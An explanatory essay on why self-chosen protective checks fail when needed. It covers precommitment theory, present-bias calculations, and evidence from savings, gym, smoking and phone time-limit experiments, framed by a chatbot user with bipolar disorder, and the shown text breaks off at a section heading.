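# Why safety checks that users choose for themselves give way when they are needed

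## What a self-chosen check is and where it can fail

A self-chosen check is a protection that a person chooses to set up in advance against their own later behaviour. Examples include savings accounts with a penalty for early withdrawal, time limits on phone apps and voluntary bans from casinos. People set up such checks for a particular condition, the target state, such as a craving, a manic episode, a psychosis or a suicidal crisis. The target state often changes what the person wants, believes or can manage, and a check that follows the person's current wishes changes with them.

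An instruction to a chatbot can be a self-chosen check too. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder, which causes episodes of mania and depression, uses an AI assistant for her work. She knows that her manias begin with sleepless nights and grand business plans. While she is well, she tells the assistant to stop helping with business ideas after midnight and to remind her to go to bed. Four months later, she is manic and asks it for an investor pitch at three in the morning. When the assistant brings up her instruction, she replies that she wrote it when she was low and timid, that she has never thought more clearly, and that it no longer applies.

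The same person has now given two conflicting instructions, and she means the second one. Most software follows the latest instruction, which is usually right because somebody who asked for kilometres in March and miles in July wants miles. Here that rule cancels the protective instruction in the very situation she wrote it for. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported that clinicians have proposed that patients write instructions of this kind, but whether a chatbot would keep to them depends on its provider's rules for conflicting instructions.

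### Ulysses and precommitment

The best-known self-chosen check comes from Homer's *Odyssey*, and it worked. The goddess Circe warns Odysseus, whom the Romans called Ulysses, that the Sirens' song draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear it and live, so he stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to add more rope if he begs them to let him go. When he hears the song, he signals with his eyebrows for them to free him, but two of them tie him tighter while the others row. They untie him only when the ship is out of earshot of the Sirens.

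Odysseus's restraint worked mainly because other people controlled it. A man who ties himself up can usually untie himself, but Odysseus had his crew tie him and told them beforehand how to respond if he begged to be released. The wax in their ears kept them from hearing the song that overcame him. According to the Dickinson College Commentaries, the crew follow orders until the ship is out of range, so his release did not depend on his own opinion. He was also lucky that he needed his hands for nothing else in the meantime, and that he knew where the danger lay and that it would end within a short stretch of sea. Few people who expect a relapse know where the danger lies or when it will end.

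A Ulysses contract is a precommitment in which someone asks others to hold them to a decision even if they later protest. Its psychiatric form is the self-binding directive, a document in which someone asks to be treated during a future episode even if they refuse treatment at the time.

Precommitment, the restricting or penalising of one's own future options in advance, entered economics in the mid-1950s through two unconnected papers. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, opened his argument with Odysseus's order to his crew. As Ainslie recalls in *"Eyes Open" Self Control*, the economist Alfred Marshall had already noticed such behaviour in poor households, which bought coal and alcohol in small, expensive quantities rather than keep a cheaper stock at home. Strotz added a reason why a sensible person would need such devices.

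Strotz's reason is the way people discount the future. Suppose someone in 1956 plans how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958. When 1957 arrives, the plan will still look best to him only if he weighs the two years against each other as he did before. Strotz proved that this holds in general only for a person who discounts all future dates at one constant rate. Anyone who gives extra weight to whatever is close will abandon the plan, even without learning anything new. Such a person can precommit, either irrevocably or, in Strotz's words, "by contriving a penalty for his future self". Or he can plan consistently, by rejecting every plan he knows he will break and choosing the best of the rest. For example, a runner who admits that he will never train in winter can plan for summer only. Strotz saw precommitment everywhere in ordinary life, including in Christmas savings clubs that paid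 poor interest and in his own choice to take his salary in twelve instalments rather than nine.

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the same device as a way to bargain with opponents. He turned to self-control only in the 1970s. He imagines a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, then shows the seller the bet and leaves him to accept $16,000 or nothing. Schelling notes that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. To prevent this, the buyer might bet with many people at once or with someone too far away to reach, or he might send an agent whose orders nobody can change in time.

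A person's later self is in the same position as the seller, who wants the third party to release the buyer from a commitment, but the later self can reach the third party more easily. A friend who keeps someone's bank card protects them only as long as the friend can resist a persuasive call at midnight. Schelling's remark that a bargainer gains by being unavailable for messages fits Ulysses' crew quite well, since the wax in their ears kept them from hearing his orders to untie him.

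### Four points of failure

A check can fail at enrolment if the person never signs up. The woman in the example may never write her instruction, because she feels well and the last episode seems far away, or because she doubts she will have another.

A self-chosen check can fail at the trigger, the step that detects the target state. Odysseus's crew didn't have to detect anything, because they tied him up before they reached the island. A chatbot does, and a manic user probably won't tell it that she is manic. It therefore needs independent signals, meaning evidence of the target state other than whether she currently wants the check. Examples are the time of day, several nights without sleep and a sudden change in spending. Each of these can also mislead. For example, people stay up late for ordinary reasons.

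Enforcement means carrying out the measure. An assistant that recognises the situation and adds a line about sleep, but still writes the investor pitch, has enforced very little.

The last point where a check can fail is exit, the person's power to cancel it. She can delete the instruction, argue the assistant out of following it, or open a rival product that never received it. People can drop a soft commitment with little effort or penalty, while a hard one either penalizes them for dropping it or binds them for a set time.

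Losses at the four points compound. In an invented example, 40 of 100 people who would benefit from a check enrol. The trigger fires for 30 of them when the target state occurs, the measure takes effect for 27 of those, and 18 of the 27 cancel it. A designer who looks only at enforcement sees a 90 per cent success rate (27 of 30), but only nine of the original 100 people are protected.

### What the target state changes

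Cravings change what people want, even though their beliefs can stay the same. Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups craving with hunger, pain, anger and sexual desire as "visceral factors", which feel good or bad in themselves and also alter how much a person wants other things. As they grow stronger, they crowd out other goals. Loewenstein cites a description of cocaine binges in which food, sleep, money and family lose all significance for the user. He also retells the case of Charlie T., a former heroin user who rushed out to find the drug after a long abstinence, knowing as he did it that it was a disaster. An obstacle or another person at the door might have helped him, but more information would not have.

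Mania and psychosis can change people's beliefs and make them lose insight, which in psychiatry means awareness of being ill and needing treatment. Someone who wrote a check to guard against mania then sees it as a precaution against a danger that does not exist. Chang and Huang (2025), in *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder*, measured insight in 52 patients admitted to a Taiwanese hospital with acute mania. Patients with more severe mania had poorer insight, with a correlation of 0.81, and those with poorer insight rated their own need for treatment lower.

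Part of that correlation comes from overlap, because insight is one of the eleven items on the mania scale that Chang and Huang used. Overlap does not explain all of it, since elevated mood and raised activity each correlated with poor insight at about 0.7. The study also assessed each patient only once, after an average of three weeks in hospital, when they had partly recovered. The earlier work that Chang and Huang cite is better evidence for change within a person. It found that insight improves as manic symptoms subside.

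Other states lower a person's ability to use a check. A severely depressed person may want protection and know why, yet not manage to find the settings page, fill in the form or ring the number. Loewenstein writes that visceral states in general, at their most intense, come close to ruling out decisions, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel without deciding to.

Designing a check to handle one change in a user's state can make it work less well after another. Delays and extra steps hold back a person with a craving, but they also keep a depressed person from using a check that they have to start themselves. Explanations of risk may help someone who has forgotten the danger, but someone who has become certain there is no danger will take them as an insult. A single illness can cause such changes in turn, as bipolar disorder does when depression follows mania.

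### The hot-cold empathy gap

This matters more because calm people are bad at foreseeing it. Psychologists call an aroused condition such as craving, anger or pain a "hot" state and a calm one "cold". The hot-cold empathy gap is the tendency of people in one state to misjudge how they will behave in the other. Calm people underestimate how strongly a hot state will affect them. People in a hot state also overestimate how long their current preferences will last, which is why the woman at three in the morning can cancel her instruction in good faith.

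Loewenstein doubts that experience corrects the error, even in people who have been through the state many times. "We are always going to mis-predict how we're going to behave", he told Social Science Space for *George Loewenstein on Hot and Cold Affect* (2022), referring to predictions that people make in a cold state about a hot one. That is an interview remark, not a finding, but the experiments in *Visceral Drives in Retrospect* suggest why people are slow to learn. Tired participants explained past behaviour mainly by visceral influences such as fatigue. Rested participants gave those influences too little weight and looked for other reasons, even when the behaviour was their own. Someone who sets up a check while calm has therefore partly forgotten how strong those influences were in the last episode.

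These studies covered everyday states and did not measure the error for mania or psychosis. But they suggest that a written record of earlier episodes, or the account of a relative who was there, may be a better guide to how strong a check should be than the person's own memory.

### How much an exit has to cost

To work out how strong a check must be, suppose that keeping to a plan brings discomfort C at the moment of temptation and a benefit B later. For the woman in the example, C is the frustration of closing the laptop, and B is a night's sleep and a smaller risk of a full episode.

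The standard model of the conflict is present bias, extra weight on what happens now. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000), in *Choice and Procrastination*, take it from work by Phelps and Pollak and by Laibson. In their formula a person values a stream of experiences u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on as

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + …)

where δ is ordinary patience and β, a number below 1 for anyone with the bias, shrinks everything that is not immediate. Set δ to 1 to keep the sums short. Viewed from a week before, both C and B lie in the future, β shrinks both alike, and the plan is worth keeping if B > C. In the moment C is immediate and only B shrinks, so the person keeps to the plan only if βB > C.

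Now add a check that makes breaking the plan cost an immediate K, whether in money, effort or embarrassment. Keeping to the plan is worth βB − C to her at that moment, and breaking it is worth −K. She keeps to it if

βB + K > C.

Suppose B is 10, C is 7 and β is 0.5. In advance, the plan offers a woman a net gain of 3. In the moment, the benefit counts for only 5, which is less than C, so without a check she breaks the plan. Any penalty K above 2 would make her keep it. If she knows this about herself, she might set K at 3. She then keeps the plan, gets the net gain and never incurs the penalty. This is the favourable case for self-chosen checks, and it is plausible.

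If K falls due later, as with a charge on next month's bill, β reduces it too. She then keeps to the plan if β(B + K) > C, so K has to exceed 4 instead of 2. Immediate, irritating friction can therefore be better at keeping her to the plan than a larger fine that arrives later.

Most people probably do not know their own β. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person partially naive if she knows she has a self-control problem but underestimates its size, so that her estimate of β lies between its true value and 1. Suppose she believes her β is 0.65. She expects the benefit to weigh 6.5 in the moment, calculates that any K above 0.5 will be enough, and sets K at 1 to be safe. When the evening comes, the benefit weighs only 5, and the check raises the total to 6, which is still less than 7. She breaks the plan and pays the penalty, which leaves her worse off than if she had never signed up.

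The smallest penalty she thinks sufficient is less than the one she needs by B times the gap between her believed and true β, here 10 × 0.15 = 1.5. If people choose the smallest penalty that seems enough, any naivety leaves them with too weak a check. John's *When Commitment Fails* derives the general result that an offer of commitment helps people who know themselves fully but may harm those who are slightly naive. A generous safety margin would protect the slightly naive. John also finds that take-up rises with naivety, because people who underestimate their problem also underestimate what an effective commitment will cost them. In this example, that holds only up to a believed β of 0.7. Above that, the woman expects to keep to the plan unaided and sees no reason to enrol.

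So far β and C have stayed the same from one evening to the next, but a target state changes them. If mania or craving raises the momentary cost of keeping to the plan from 7 to 12, K must exceed 7, and the penalty of 3 that was enough on every ordinary evening is too small. If she also believes that she is not ill and that the plan protects her from nothing, she no longer counts the benefit, and K must exceed 12.

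| Situation | Cost of keeping the plan now | Weight of the later benefit now | Exit cost must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evening, as she predicts it | 7 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Ordinary evening, as it is | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Target state, stronger wants | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Target state, stronger wants and no belief in the danger | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The third row depends on the calm woman being justified in still counting the cost as 7. If the true cost of keeping the plan were 12 and its benefit 10, the plan would be a bad one even on a calm view, and a check that held her to it would harm her. Loewenstein offers grounds for counting the cost as 7 when he separates visceral factors from tastes. Visceral factors come and go with circumstances and don't lastingly change what a person is disposed to want. On that account, the extra 5 comes from the episode and not from her tastes. But he also insists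 that such states make people feel better or worse directly, whatever they consume, and an unsatisfied craving hurts. As far as the extra 5 is real suffering, she ought to count it when she draws up the plan, and because of the empathy gap she will probably count too little. How much of the 5 is distortion can't be worked out from the algebra. Strotz ran into a related difficulty and concluded that a person over time is "an infinity of individuals", whose interests are as hard to weigh against each other as those of separate people.

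Making K enormous would make the plan effectively irrevocable, which is a problem if circumstances change. Strotz found precommitment easy to observe and thought the real puzzle was why people don't use it even more. His explanation was risk and uncertainty. People can't be sure what they will want or what will happen, and they will give something up to keep their options open. Suppose the plan above is irrevocable, and there is a probability q that a real emergency raises the true cost of keeping to it from 7 to 40. The plan is then worth 3 in the ordinary case and −30 in the emergency, or 3 − 33q on average, which is positive only if q is below about 9 per cent. An irrevocable commitment suits a short and predictable danger like the Sirens. For a long or uncertain one, a person needs an exit that opens in a real emergency but stays shut in the target state. A price alone can't provide this,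 since a person in either situation may be willing to pay it.

Present bias also affects enrolment, because setting up a check takes effort now and brings protection later. Suppose a thorough set-up takes 3 units of effort and then gives 1 unit of benefit a day. With β at 0.5, future effort and benefits count half as much as present ones. Doing the set-up today counts as 3, while doing it tomorrow counts as only 2 today, 1.5 for the effort and 0.5 for the lost day of protection. A fully naive person puts it off, sincerely expecting to do it tomorrow, and reasons the same way the next day.

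O'Donoghue and Rabin's main result is that more choice can make this worse. Suppose the settings page also has a simple switch that takes 0.5 in effort and is worth 0.6 a day. If it were the only option, she would flip it at once, because waiting a day would weigh 0.55 against the 0.5 of doing it now. With the thorough version beside it, she plans to do that instead, never gets to it, and ends up with no protection. Their model lets a person complete only one task, and only once, so a designer can avoid this problem by letting people flip the switch today and add the rest later.

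### Why averages mislead

The states a check is meant for are rare, so most of the evidence about it comes from ordinary use. In an invented example, a check holds in 95 per cent of ordinary sessions and 20 per cent of crisis sessions, and crises make up 2 per cent of all sessions. Overall, the check holds in 0.98 × 95 + 0.02 × 20 = 93.5 per cent of sessions. A company could truthfully publish that figure even though the check fails in four out of five crises.

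The average is also a poor guide to improvement. Suppose one team makes the check hold in every crisis and changes nothing else. The overall rate rises to 95.1 per cent. A second team makes the check a little less annoying, which also makes it easier to dismiss. It now holds in 97 per cent of ordinary sessions but only 5 per cent of crises, and the overall rate rises to 95.2 per cent. Anyone who compares the two versions by their averages will pick the second.

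Examining the failures more closely might not reveal the problem either. In the original version, about three-quarters of the failures happen in ordinary sessions because there are so many of them, so a reviewer who reads a random sample of failures will mostly see people who wanted ten more minutes. To find out whether a check works in the target state, researchers have to separately count the sessions in which the user was in that state, which would be twenty in a thousand. They have to identify those sessions by some means other than asking the user.

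## Savings and gym contracts that people write for themselves

In September 2012, marketers from a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao began offering poor households a savings account that fined them for not saving. Clients chose how much to save, by when, and the size of the fine. The account raised savings a great deal on average, but more than half of those who opened one broke their plan and paid the fine. Experiments like this, with money, exercise and cigarettes, measure who signs up for a self-chosen check and whether it then holds, both of which are hard to measure in a psychiatric crisis.

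### A fine for not saving

John designed the account with the bank and found her sample door to door near two of its branches. The 913 people, nearly all women, managed their household's budget and had a large expense coming up, such as school fees, a house repair or Christmas presents. A week after a first survey, a marketer visited and helped them write a savings plan with a goal, a date and equal instalments. The median plan was to save 2,400 pesos, a little more than a household's weekly income, over about four and a half months. The marketer also offered everyone an ordinary account with 100 pesos already in it.

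A random half of the sample was then offered the instalment account, which made the plan binding. Clients could fall two instalments behind, but at the third the bank closed the account, deducted the fine and returned the rest. Clients set the fine themselves, at no less than 150 pesos, or 250 for larger goals, and it went to charity because many people there distrusted banks. A quarter of the sample was instead offered an account that required no further deposits but locked in their savings until they reached a date or an amount of their choice. The remaining quarter served as a control group.

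Of the 423 people who heard the instalment offer, 114 (27 per cent) opened an account. Another 45 signed the contract but did not hand over the opening deposit when the marketer returned for it a week later. By their goal dates, people who heard the offer, including those who turned it down, had an average of 429 pesos more in the bank than the control group, which had saved only 27. The difference was about three days' wages. A larger share of people, 42 per cent, took the locked account, but it raised savings by only 148 pesos.

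The averages combine two very different outcomes. Fifty-one of the 114 clients paid every instalment. The other 63, or 55 per cent, defaulted and typically lost between 150 and 300 pesos, at least a day's wage. Thirty-five of them deposited nothing after the opening deposit. For 31 clients, the fine used up the entire balance. The locked account was less risky but also less effective, and 79 per cent of its clients never made a second deposit.

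Whether the bank helped its clients overall depends on how one weighs their gains against their losses. The defaulters lost 11,370 pesos altogether. The successful clients could have covered this loss by giving up 223 pesos each, about 8 per cent of the average successful goal, and John argues that they may well have gained more than that. But the defaulters, who were poor, received no such compensation.

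### Why the fines did not hold

A default is not always a mistake, since someone whose child falls ill may be right to abandon a savings plan. But emergencies probably do not explain most of the defaults in John's study, because they can happen at any time and most clients who defaulted did so at the start. People in her survey reported about 0.03 emergencies per week, whereas 31 per cent of clients stopped right after opening the account. The contract also released people without a fine after a medical emergency, a death in the family, a move or a natural disaster, and no client used this provision.

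John thinks many clients were partially naive. Eighty per cent chose the smallest fine the bank allowed, a day's wage, which suggests they thought it would be enough to keep them saving. To test this, she used two sets of questions to measure self-knowledge separately from the decision to enrol. The first set asked people to choose between a smaller sum and a larger one a month later, with the wait starting either now or in a month. She classed people as present-biased if they demanded more for waiting when the wait started now. The second set asked people to imagine winning ten restaurant dinners to use over two years, and to say how many they would ideally eat in the first year and how many they would be tempted to eat. A present-biased person who reports a wide gap between the two numbers presumably knows about their bias.

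Present-biased people who reported more temptation, and so seemed more aware of their bias, were less likely to open an account, and less likely to open one and then default. Those who did open one chose larger fines. Present bias without this awareness did not predict whether people opened an account. This fits the theory that people who are aware of their bias realise a small fine won't be enough to make them save, so they either choose a larger one or don't open an account. Some of the others seem to have learned from the experience. When marketers invited clients to pre-order the account for a second round, 71 per cent of defaulters declined, compared with 35 per cent of those who had succeeded. Some of the successful clients may have had nothing more to save for.

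The evidence for this reading is suggestive but thin. The money questions identified only 17 per cent of the sample, and 22 per cent of the defaulters, as present-biased, so the combined measure gives little information about most of the people who defaulted. Among clients alone, the estimate of its link with default was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Defaults were also more common among women with little say over household money. John suggests that some of them learned only after enrolling that their families objected to setting money aside every week. These women may have defaulted because they misjudged their families' cooperation rather than their own willpower.

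### Follow-through in other experiments

Defaults on this scale also occur outside the Philippines. John reviewed other experiments and worked out how many of the people who took up each commitment kept it. The table gives most of her results.

| Commitment | Took it up | Counted as following through | Share of takers who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instalment account with a fine | 27% | Paid every instalment | 45% |
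| Locked account, same experiment | 42% | Any deposit after the first | 21% |
| Earlier locked account (SEED) | 28% | Any deposit after the first | 50% |
| Tax refund promised to a locked account | 37% | Deposited the refund | 43% |
| Smokers' deposit, lost on a failed nicotine test | 11% | Passed at six months | 34% |
| Bets on losing weight | not measured | Won the bet | 20% |
| Prepaid doctor's visits for high blood pressure | 14% | Went at least once | 34% |
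| Pledge to keep going to the gym | 12% | Never went 14 days without a visit | 63% |
| Pay that depended on a blood-alcohol test | 32–49% | Passed the test | 63% |
| Students' own essay deadlines | 68% | Handed in on time | 100% |
| Data-entry workers' daily targets | 36% | Met the target | 97% |

The rates are hard to compare, because making one more deposit is far easier than giving up smoking. People who fail can also end up better off than if they had not tried. A smoker who fails the test may still have cut down, and a drinker may have had fewer drinks.

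Branch and Mosenkis, in *Do You Know Your Future Self?*, a 2022 article for the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, conclude from the review that it is normal for more than half of the people who take up a commitment contract to fail. That is a fair summary of the savings contracts and most of the health contracts, but not of those for work and study. The data-entry workers stood to lose half of their pay for the day and chose cautious targets. They seem to have used the contract to stop themselves from going home early, not to achieve more than usual. Branch and Mosenkis suggest that commitments may be better at preserving a good habit than at creating one. If so, a commitment is more likely to work for a person who is well and wants to keep sleeping regularly than for a person who has never kept regular hours, at least until an episode begins.

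### Signing up at the gym

Economists have often treated demand for commitment as a sign that people know they have a self-control problem. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Who Chooses Commitment?* with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Members chose between $80 outright and $80 only if they came at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional offer can never pay more, so it makes sense only for people who want to put pressure on themselves, yet 49 per cent chose it. The share was 64 per cent with a threshold of 8 visits and 32 per cent with a threshold of 16.

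The researchers then offered contracts for going to the gym less. Members could have $80 outright, or $80 only if they went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent took these contracts, although presumably very few needed help to exercise less. People who expected to go far more often than the limit, and so stood to lose the money, took the contracts almost as often as people who expected to stay below it.

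People who took a contract to go to the gym more were also more likely than others to take one to go less. If the two choices had been unrelated, roughly three in ten of them would have taken both, but the actual share was higher. Carrera and colleagues ruled out the simplest explanations, that members had misread the question or stopped paying attention. They think people judge unfamiliar contracts with a good deal of error, and that some like to say yes or trust that researchers wouldn't offer them something bad.

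Random errors alone can make a rare preference look common. In an example from Carrera and colleagues, 5 per cent of people want an option and everyone chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time. As a result, 14 per cent of people pick the option, and about two-thirds of them (9.5 of the 14 percentage points) don't want it. The researchers found thirty-three studies of take-up, only eight of which discussed such explanations in any depth.

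Carrera and colleagues also measured self-knowledge without using the contracts. They asked members how often they expected to come if they were paid various amounts per visit, and how much money they would give up to get those payments. Someone who expects to come eight times should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If she values it at more, the excess is what she would pay to get herself to the gym. Members on average valued an additional visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, so many of them knew they would go less often than they wanted. But those who valued it more were no more likely to take the contracts. The researchers estimated the average β, the weight people give to later costs and benefits relative to immediate ones, at 0.55, while members behaved as if they believed it was 0.84.

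Some members, chosen at random, saw their own attendance record and learned that people at this gym tended to overestimate how often they would come. This information lowered their average believed β from 0.86 to 0.78, which was still too high, and reduced demand for contracts to go more often. For example, suppose a member thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of reaching 12 visits. The contract then costs her an expected $16, and the additional exercise may be worth that much to her. If she learns that her chance is closer to 60 per cent, the expected cost doubles to $32, and she may sensibly refuse.

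The model explains why even a fairly self-aware person might refuse a contract that binds her completely. Suppose that a gym visit brings a later benefit b, and that its cost on the day, in effort and inconvenience, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Left to herself, she expects to go only if the cost is below her believed β times b. A binding commitment helps her when the cost lies between that point and b, because going is worthwhile but she would have skipped it. It hurts her when the cost is above b, since she then has to go on a day when she really should stay at home. With costs spread evenly, the commitment is worth having only if the first range is at least as wide as the second:

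b − (believed β × b) ≥ 1 − b.

With b at 0.8 and a believed β of 0.84, the first range is about 0.13 wide and the second is 0.2, so she should say no. A one-in-five chance of having good reason to stay at home is enough to make her refuse.

The contracts increased attendance. Members randomly assigned the $80 offer for 12 visits came about 3.5 more times over the four weeks. But the researchers estimated that people who chose a contract ended up worse off, by an average of $7.91 for 8 visits, $18.69 for 12 and $10.51 for 16. Some missed the threshold and lost the money. Others put off going and then crammed in too many visits at the end. The contracts still produced a modest gain for society because the forfeited money could benefit someone else, but paying everyone per visit would have produced a far larger gain.

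These losses depend on the model, and the members chose in an online survey, with the researchers' money. People are probably less likely to enrol by accident when they have to fill in forms or hand over their own savings. The 45 Filipinos who signed but then did not pay are some evidence of this. Carrera and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other contracts or behaviours.

A sign-up rate doesn't prove whether a provider's users need a check. A signature alone also doesn't show that someone thought the decision through, which matters if she later wants to cancel. The usual reason for holding someone to an earlier decision is that she considered it more carefully than the later one. But if she ticked a box just because it was there, she may be thinking seriously about it for the first time when she objects.

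### Savers and smokers who gained

Several commitments have nonetheless helped people, and one did so after it had ended. The locked account in John's experiment copied an earlier Philippine one called SEED, whose results Ashraf, Karlan and Yin published in 2006. John reports that SEED raised savings by 81 per cent on average, or about 34 pesos a month over twelve months for each person offered the account. Her own version, in a town some 70 kilometres away and with people who had little experience of banks, raised savings by about 33 pesos a month. The similar results make it unlikely that the average gain was a fluke. But in SEED, too, many clients did not follow through. Half made no deposit after the first, and six of the 62 who had set a savings target reached it within a year.

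In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied a contract for smokers, who had a real craving to resist. They worked with a bank, again on Mindanao, that approached smokers in the street. Those who accepted the contract, called CARES, put their own money into an account that paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals for six months. Most had a bank employee visit every week to collect deposits. By the end, the average client had about 550 pesos at stake, roughly the cost of six months of cigarettes. The bank returned all the money to clients who then passed a urine test for nicotine, and gave it to charity if they failed or didn't take the test.

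Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed up. The scheduled test at six months is weak evidence, since a smoker could pass it by abstaining for a few days. The test at twelve months is better evidence because the smokers had only a day or two's notice and all the money had already been returned or forfeited. In the control group, between 9 and 15 per cent passed this test, depending on how one counts people who took no test. The pass rate among smokers offered the contract was 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points higher, an increase of more than a third.

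The size of the effect is uncertain. Of the 83 clients, 21 passed at twelve months, which is only 2.7 per cent of everyone with the offer. Even if none of them would have quit otherwise, they can't account for all of the lowest estimate, 3.4 points. The rest may be chance, as the margin of error is wide. Or the offer may have prompted some people to quit even though they declined it, a possibility that Giné and colleagues raise. They also couldn't separate the effect of the money from that of the weekly visits, when a client might not want to smell of smoke. The visits clearly helped with enrolment, as 12 per cent of smokers signed up when the offer included visits and 4 per cent when it did not.

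Another group of smokers was offered wallet-sized cards with pictures of diseased lungs and other consequences of smoking. Almost everyone accepted a card, but a year later only 6 per cent said they used it to resist cigarettes, and the cards had no detectable effect on quitting. This would be expected if craving changes what people want but not what they believe, though the difference in quitting between the card and contract groups was not statistically significant.

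One successful client worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes. She held out for fear of losing her savings, stayed off cigarettes for a year, and then relapsed. When Giné and colleagues' interviewer asked her about quitting again, she said that "there are so many temptations". The contract apparently helped her resist for a time but didn't reduce the temptation at work. For other clients it may have been enough to form a habit, since 14 of the 29 who passed the test at six months passed again at twelve.

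It is unclear whether the people who signed up knew themselves best. Clients were more likely than refusers to say they avoided situations that made them want to smoke, which suggests some self-awareness. But they were also more likely to expect to quit within six months (74 per cent against 48), and two-thirds of the clients failed the test. Their expectations could reflect determination, or the overconfidence that John suspects in her savers.

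### When a harder commitment does worse

The instalment account required more of its clients than the locked one and raised savings about three times as much. In a trial in Uganda, the more demanding programme raised savings less. In *Loose knots*, Karlan and Linden (2025) studied savings programmes for school expenses in 136 primary schools, where pupils put money into a locked box and could not withdraw it until the end of term. In 39 schools, pupils then received their savings as a voucher that they could spend only on school supplies and services at a small market. In another 39, they received cash, which they could spend anywhere, including at the market. The other 58 schools had no programme.

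Pupils saved about twice as much when they knew they would get cash rather than vouchers. In 2011, the second year, deposits averaged 2,900 to 3,600 Ugandan shillings per pupil with cash (a little over a dollar) and 1,300 to 1,500 with vouchers (about half a dollar). Some of the cash schools also held a meeting to explain to parents how they could support their children's education. Only pupils in those schools ended up with more supplies and higher test scores, by 0.10 standard deviations. The meetings had no clear effect on how much pupils saved, so they probably worked by changing how families spent the money. The gain in test scores is less certain than the gain in savings, because it is only marginally significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested.

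The cash version also locked the money up until the end of term, but it didn't restrict how the money was used afterwards. Karlan and Linden think that families may have wanted some room for emergencies, or may not have trusted the market to sell decent goods at fair prices. They also cite two American studies in which the stricter accounts did better. In one, the account with the harshest penalty for early withdrawal attracted the most deposits. So these trials don't support a general rule that softer restrictions work better, but a restriction does put people off when it rules out something they may have good reason to do.

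A penalty can be too small to make people keep to a plan or so large that they refuse to sign up, and a designer who avoids one problem may run into the other. The woman in the earlier calculation needs an exit cost above 2 to keep to a plan worth 3 to her, but believes that anything above 0.5 will be enough. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that illness will stop her from keeping to the plan, and that she will still have to pay the penalty if it does. If the provider sets a minimum penalty of 1.5, she signs up, breaks the plan anyway and pays 1.5. At 3, she signs up and keeps to the plan unless she is ill. At 30, she works out that the plan is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = −0.3, and turns it down. The penalties that work lie somewhere between 1.5 and 30, and the range differs from person to person. John derives the same pattern in general, showing that raising the minimum penalty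 helps partially naive people only if it becomes large enough to make them keep to the plan or large enough to deter them from signing up.

A provider could instead refuse people whose record suggests that they will fail. Branch and Mosenkis mention this option but object that the provider would have to be very confident that it knows people better than they know themselves. John suggests penalties that grow with the size of the lapse, so that a penalty that is somewhat too weak still moves people part of the way. The smokers' contract limited losses differently. Clients built up the stake as they went along, so those who were struggling could stop adding to it. Those who failed had put in 277 pesos on average, compared with 1,080 for those who passed.

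### From craving to acute episodes

None of these experiments set out to study people in a manic episode, a psychosis or a suicidal crisis. Nicotine craving comes closest, but a smoker who craves a cigarette usually still believes that smoking is harmful and that losing 500 pesos would hurt. A manic man who is certain he is about to be rich may not care about any fine he could have afforded to set. Someone too depressed to leave the house would miss her instalments and pay the penalty, though nothing had tempted her. Larger penalties would not help either of them and would leave both poorer after the episode.

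The experiments also provide almost no evidence on how to tell when a safety check should take effect. The bank could see a missed instalment in its own records, the smokers took a urine test, and the gym could count visits. Nobody had to work out what state a person was in, or whether a bad night was the start of an episode.

The failure rates don't carry over to suicidal crises either, because a saver can miss two instalments and still reach her goal, whereas a single failure in a crisis can be fatal. But a person who has had several episodes might choose her protections more carefully than someone who says yes to a marketer at the door. None of the trials tested this, or what should happen when a client insists that she is well and that the contract no longer applies. In the savings experiment, such a client could stop paying in, pay the fine and get the rest of her money back.

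## Phone time limits that the user can dismiss

Clients who broke their savings plan in John's experiment typically lost at least a day's wage, while someone who breaks a time limit on an iPhone only has to tap the screen. The phone's built-in Screen Time tool lets people set a daily limit for one app or a category such as games. According to Apple's *iPhone User Guide*, users get a notification when their time is almost up and can then ignore the limit or extend it for the day. AirDroid's *How to Disable One More Minute of Screen Time on iPhone*, a guide from a seller of parental controls, lists three options at the limit: One More Minute, Remind Me in 15 Minutes and Ignore Limit for Today.

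The "Ignore Limit" button lets a user dismiss her own time limit just when she most wants to carry on. In the earlier calculation, a plan needed a penalty K for abandoning it to survive temptation, and here K is close to zero. A limit like this can still help someone who has been scrolling without thinking, because she may stop once she notices the time, but it does little for someone who knows she is over her limit and wants to continue.

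TikTok's own tests suggest that time prompts may do little to reduce use. The company's tool set a prompt at 60 minutes a day by default, so users had not chosen it. OPB's *Shocking revelations about teens in redacted TikTok documents* (2024) reported from court documents that average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day.

A limit can increase use if people set it too high. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, by the psychologist Nesi, describes ten experiments that Silverman, Srna and Etkin ran on this in 2023. In one, nearly 300 adults used TikTok for two days, set a limit, and used the app for two more days. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, although most people who chose it had been spending less time than that. Only those who picked the lowest setting, 40 minutes, cut their use. That comparison had no control group, but shorter experiments with random assignment found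 the same pattern. People seemed to treat a generous limit as an allowance to use up. In one experiment where the limit increased use, 51 per cent of people thought it had reduced theirs and only 8 per cent realised that they had spent more time.

### Limits that are harder to drop

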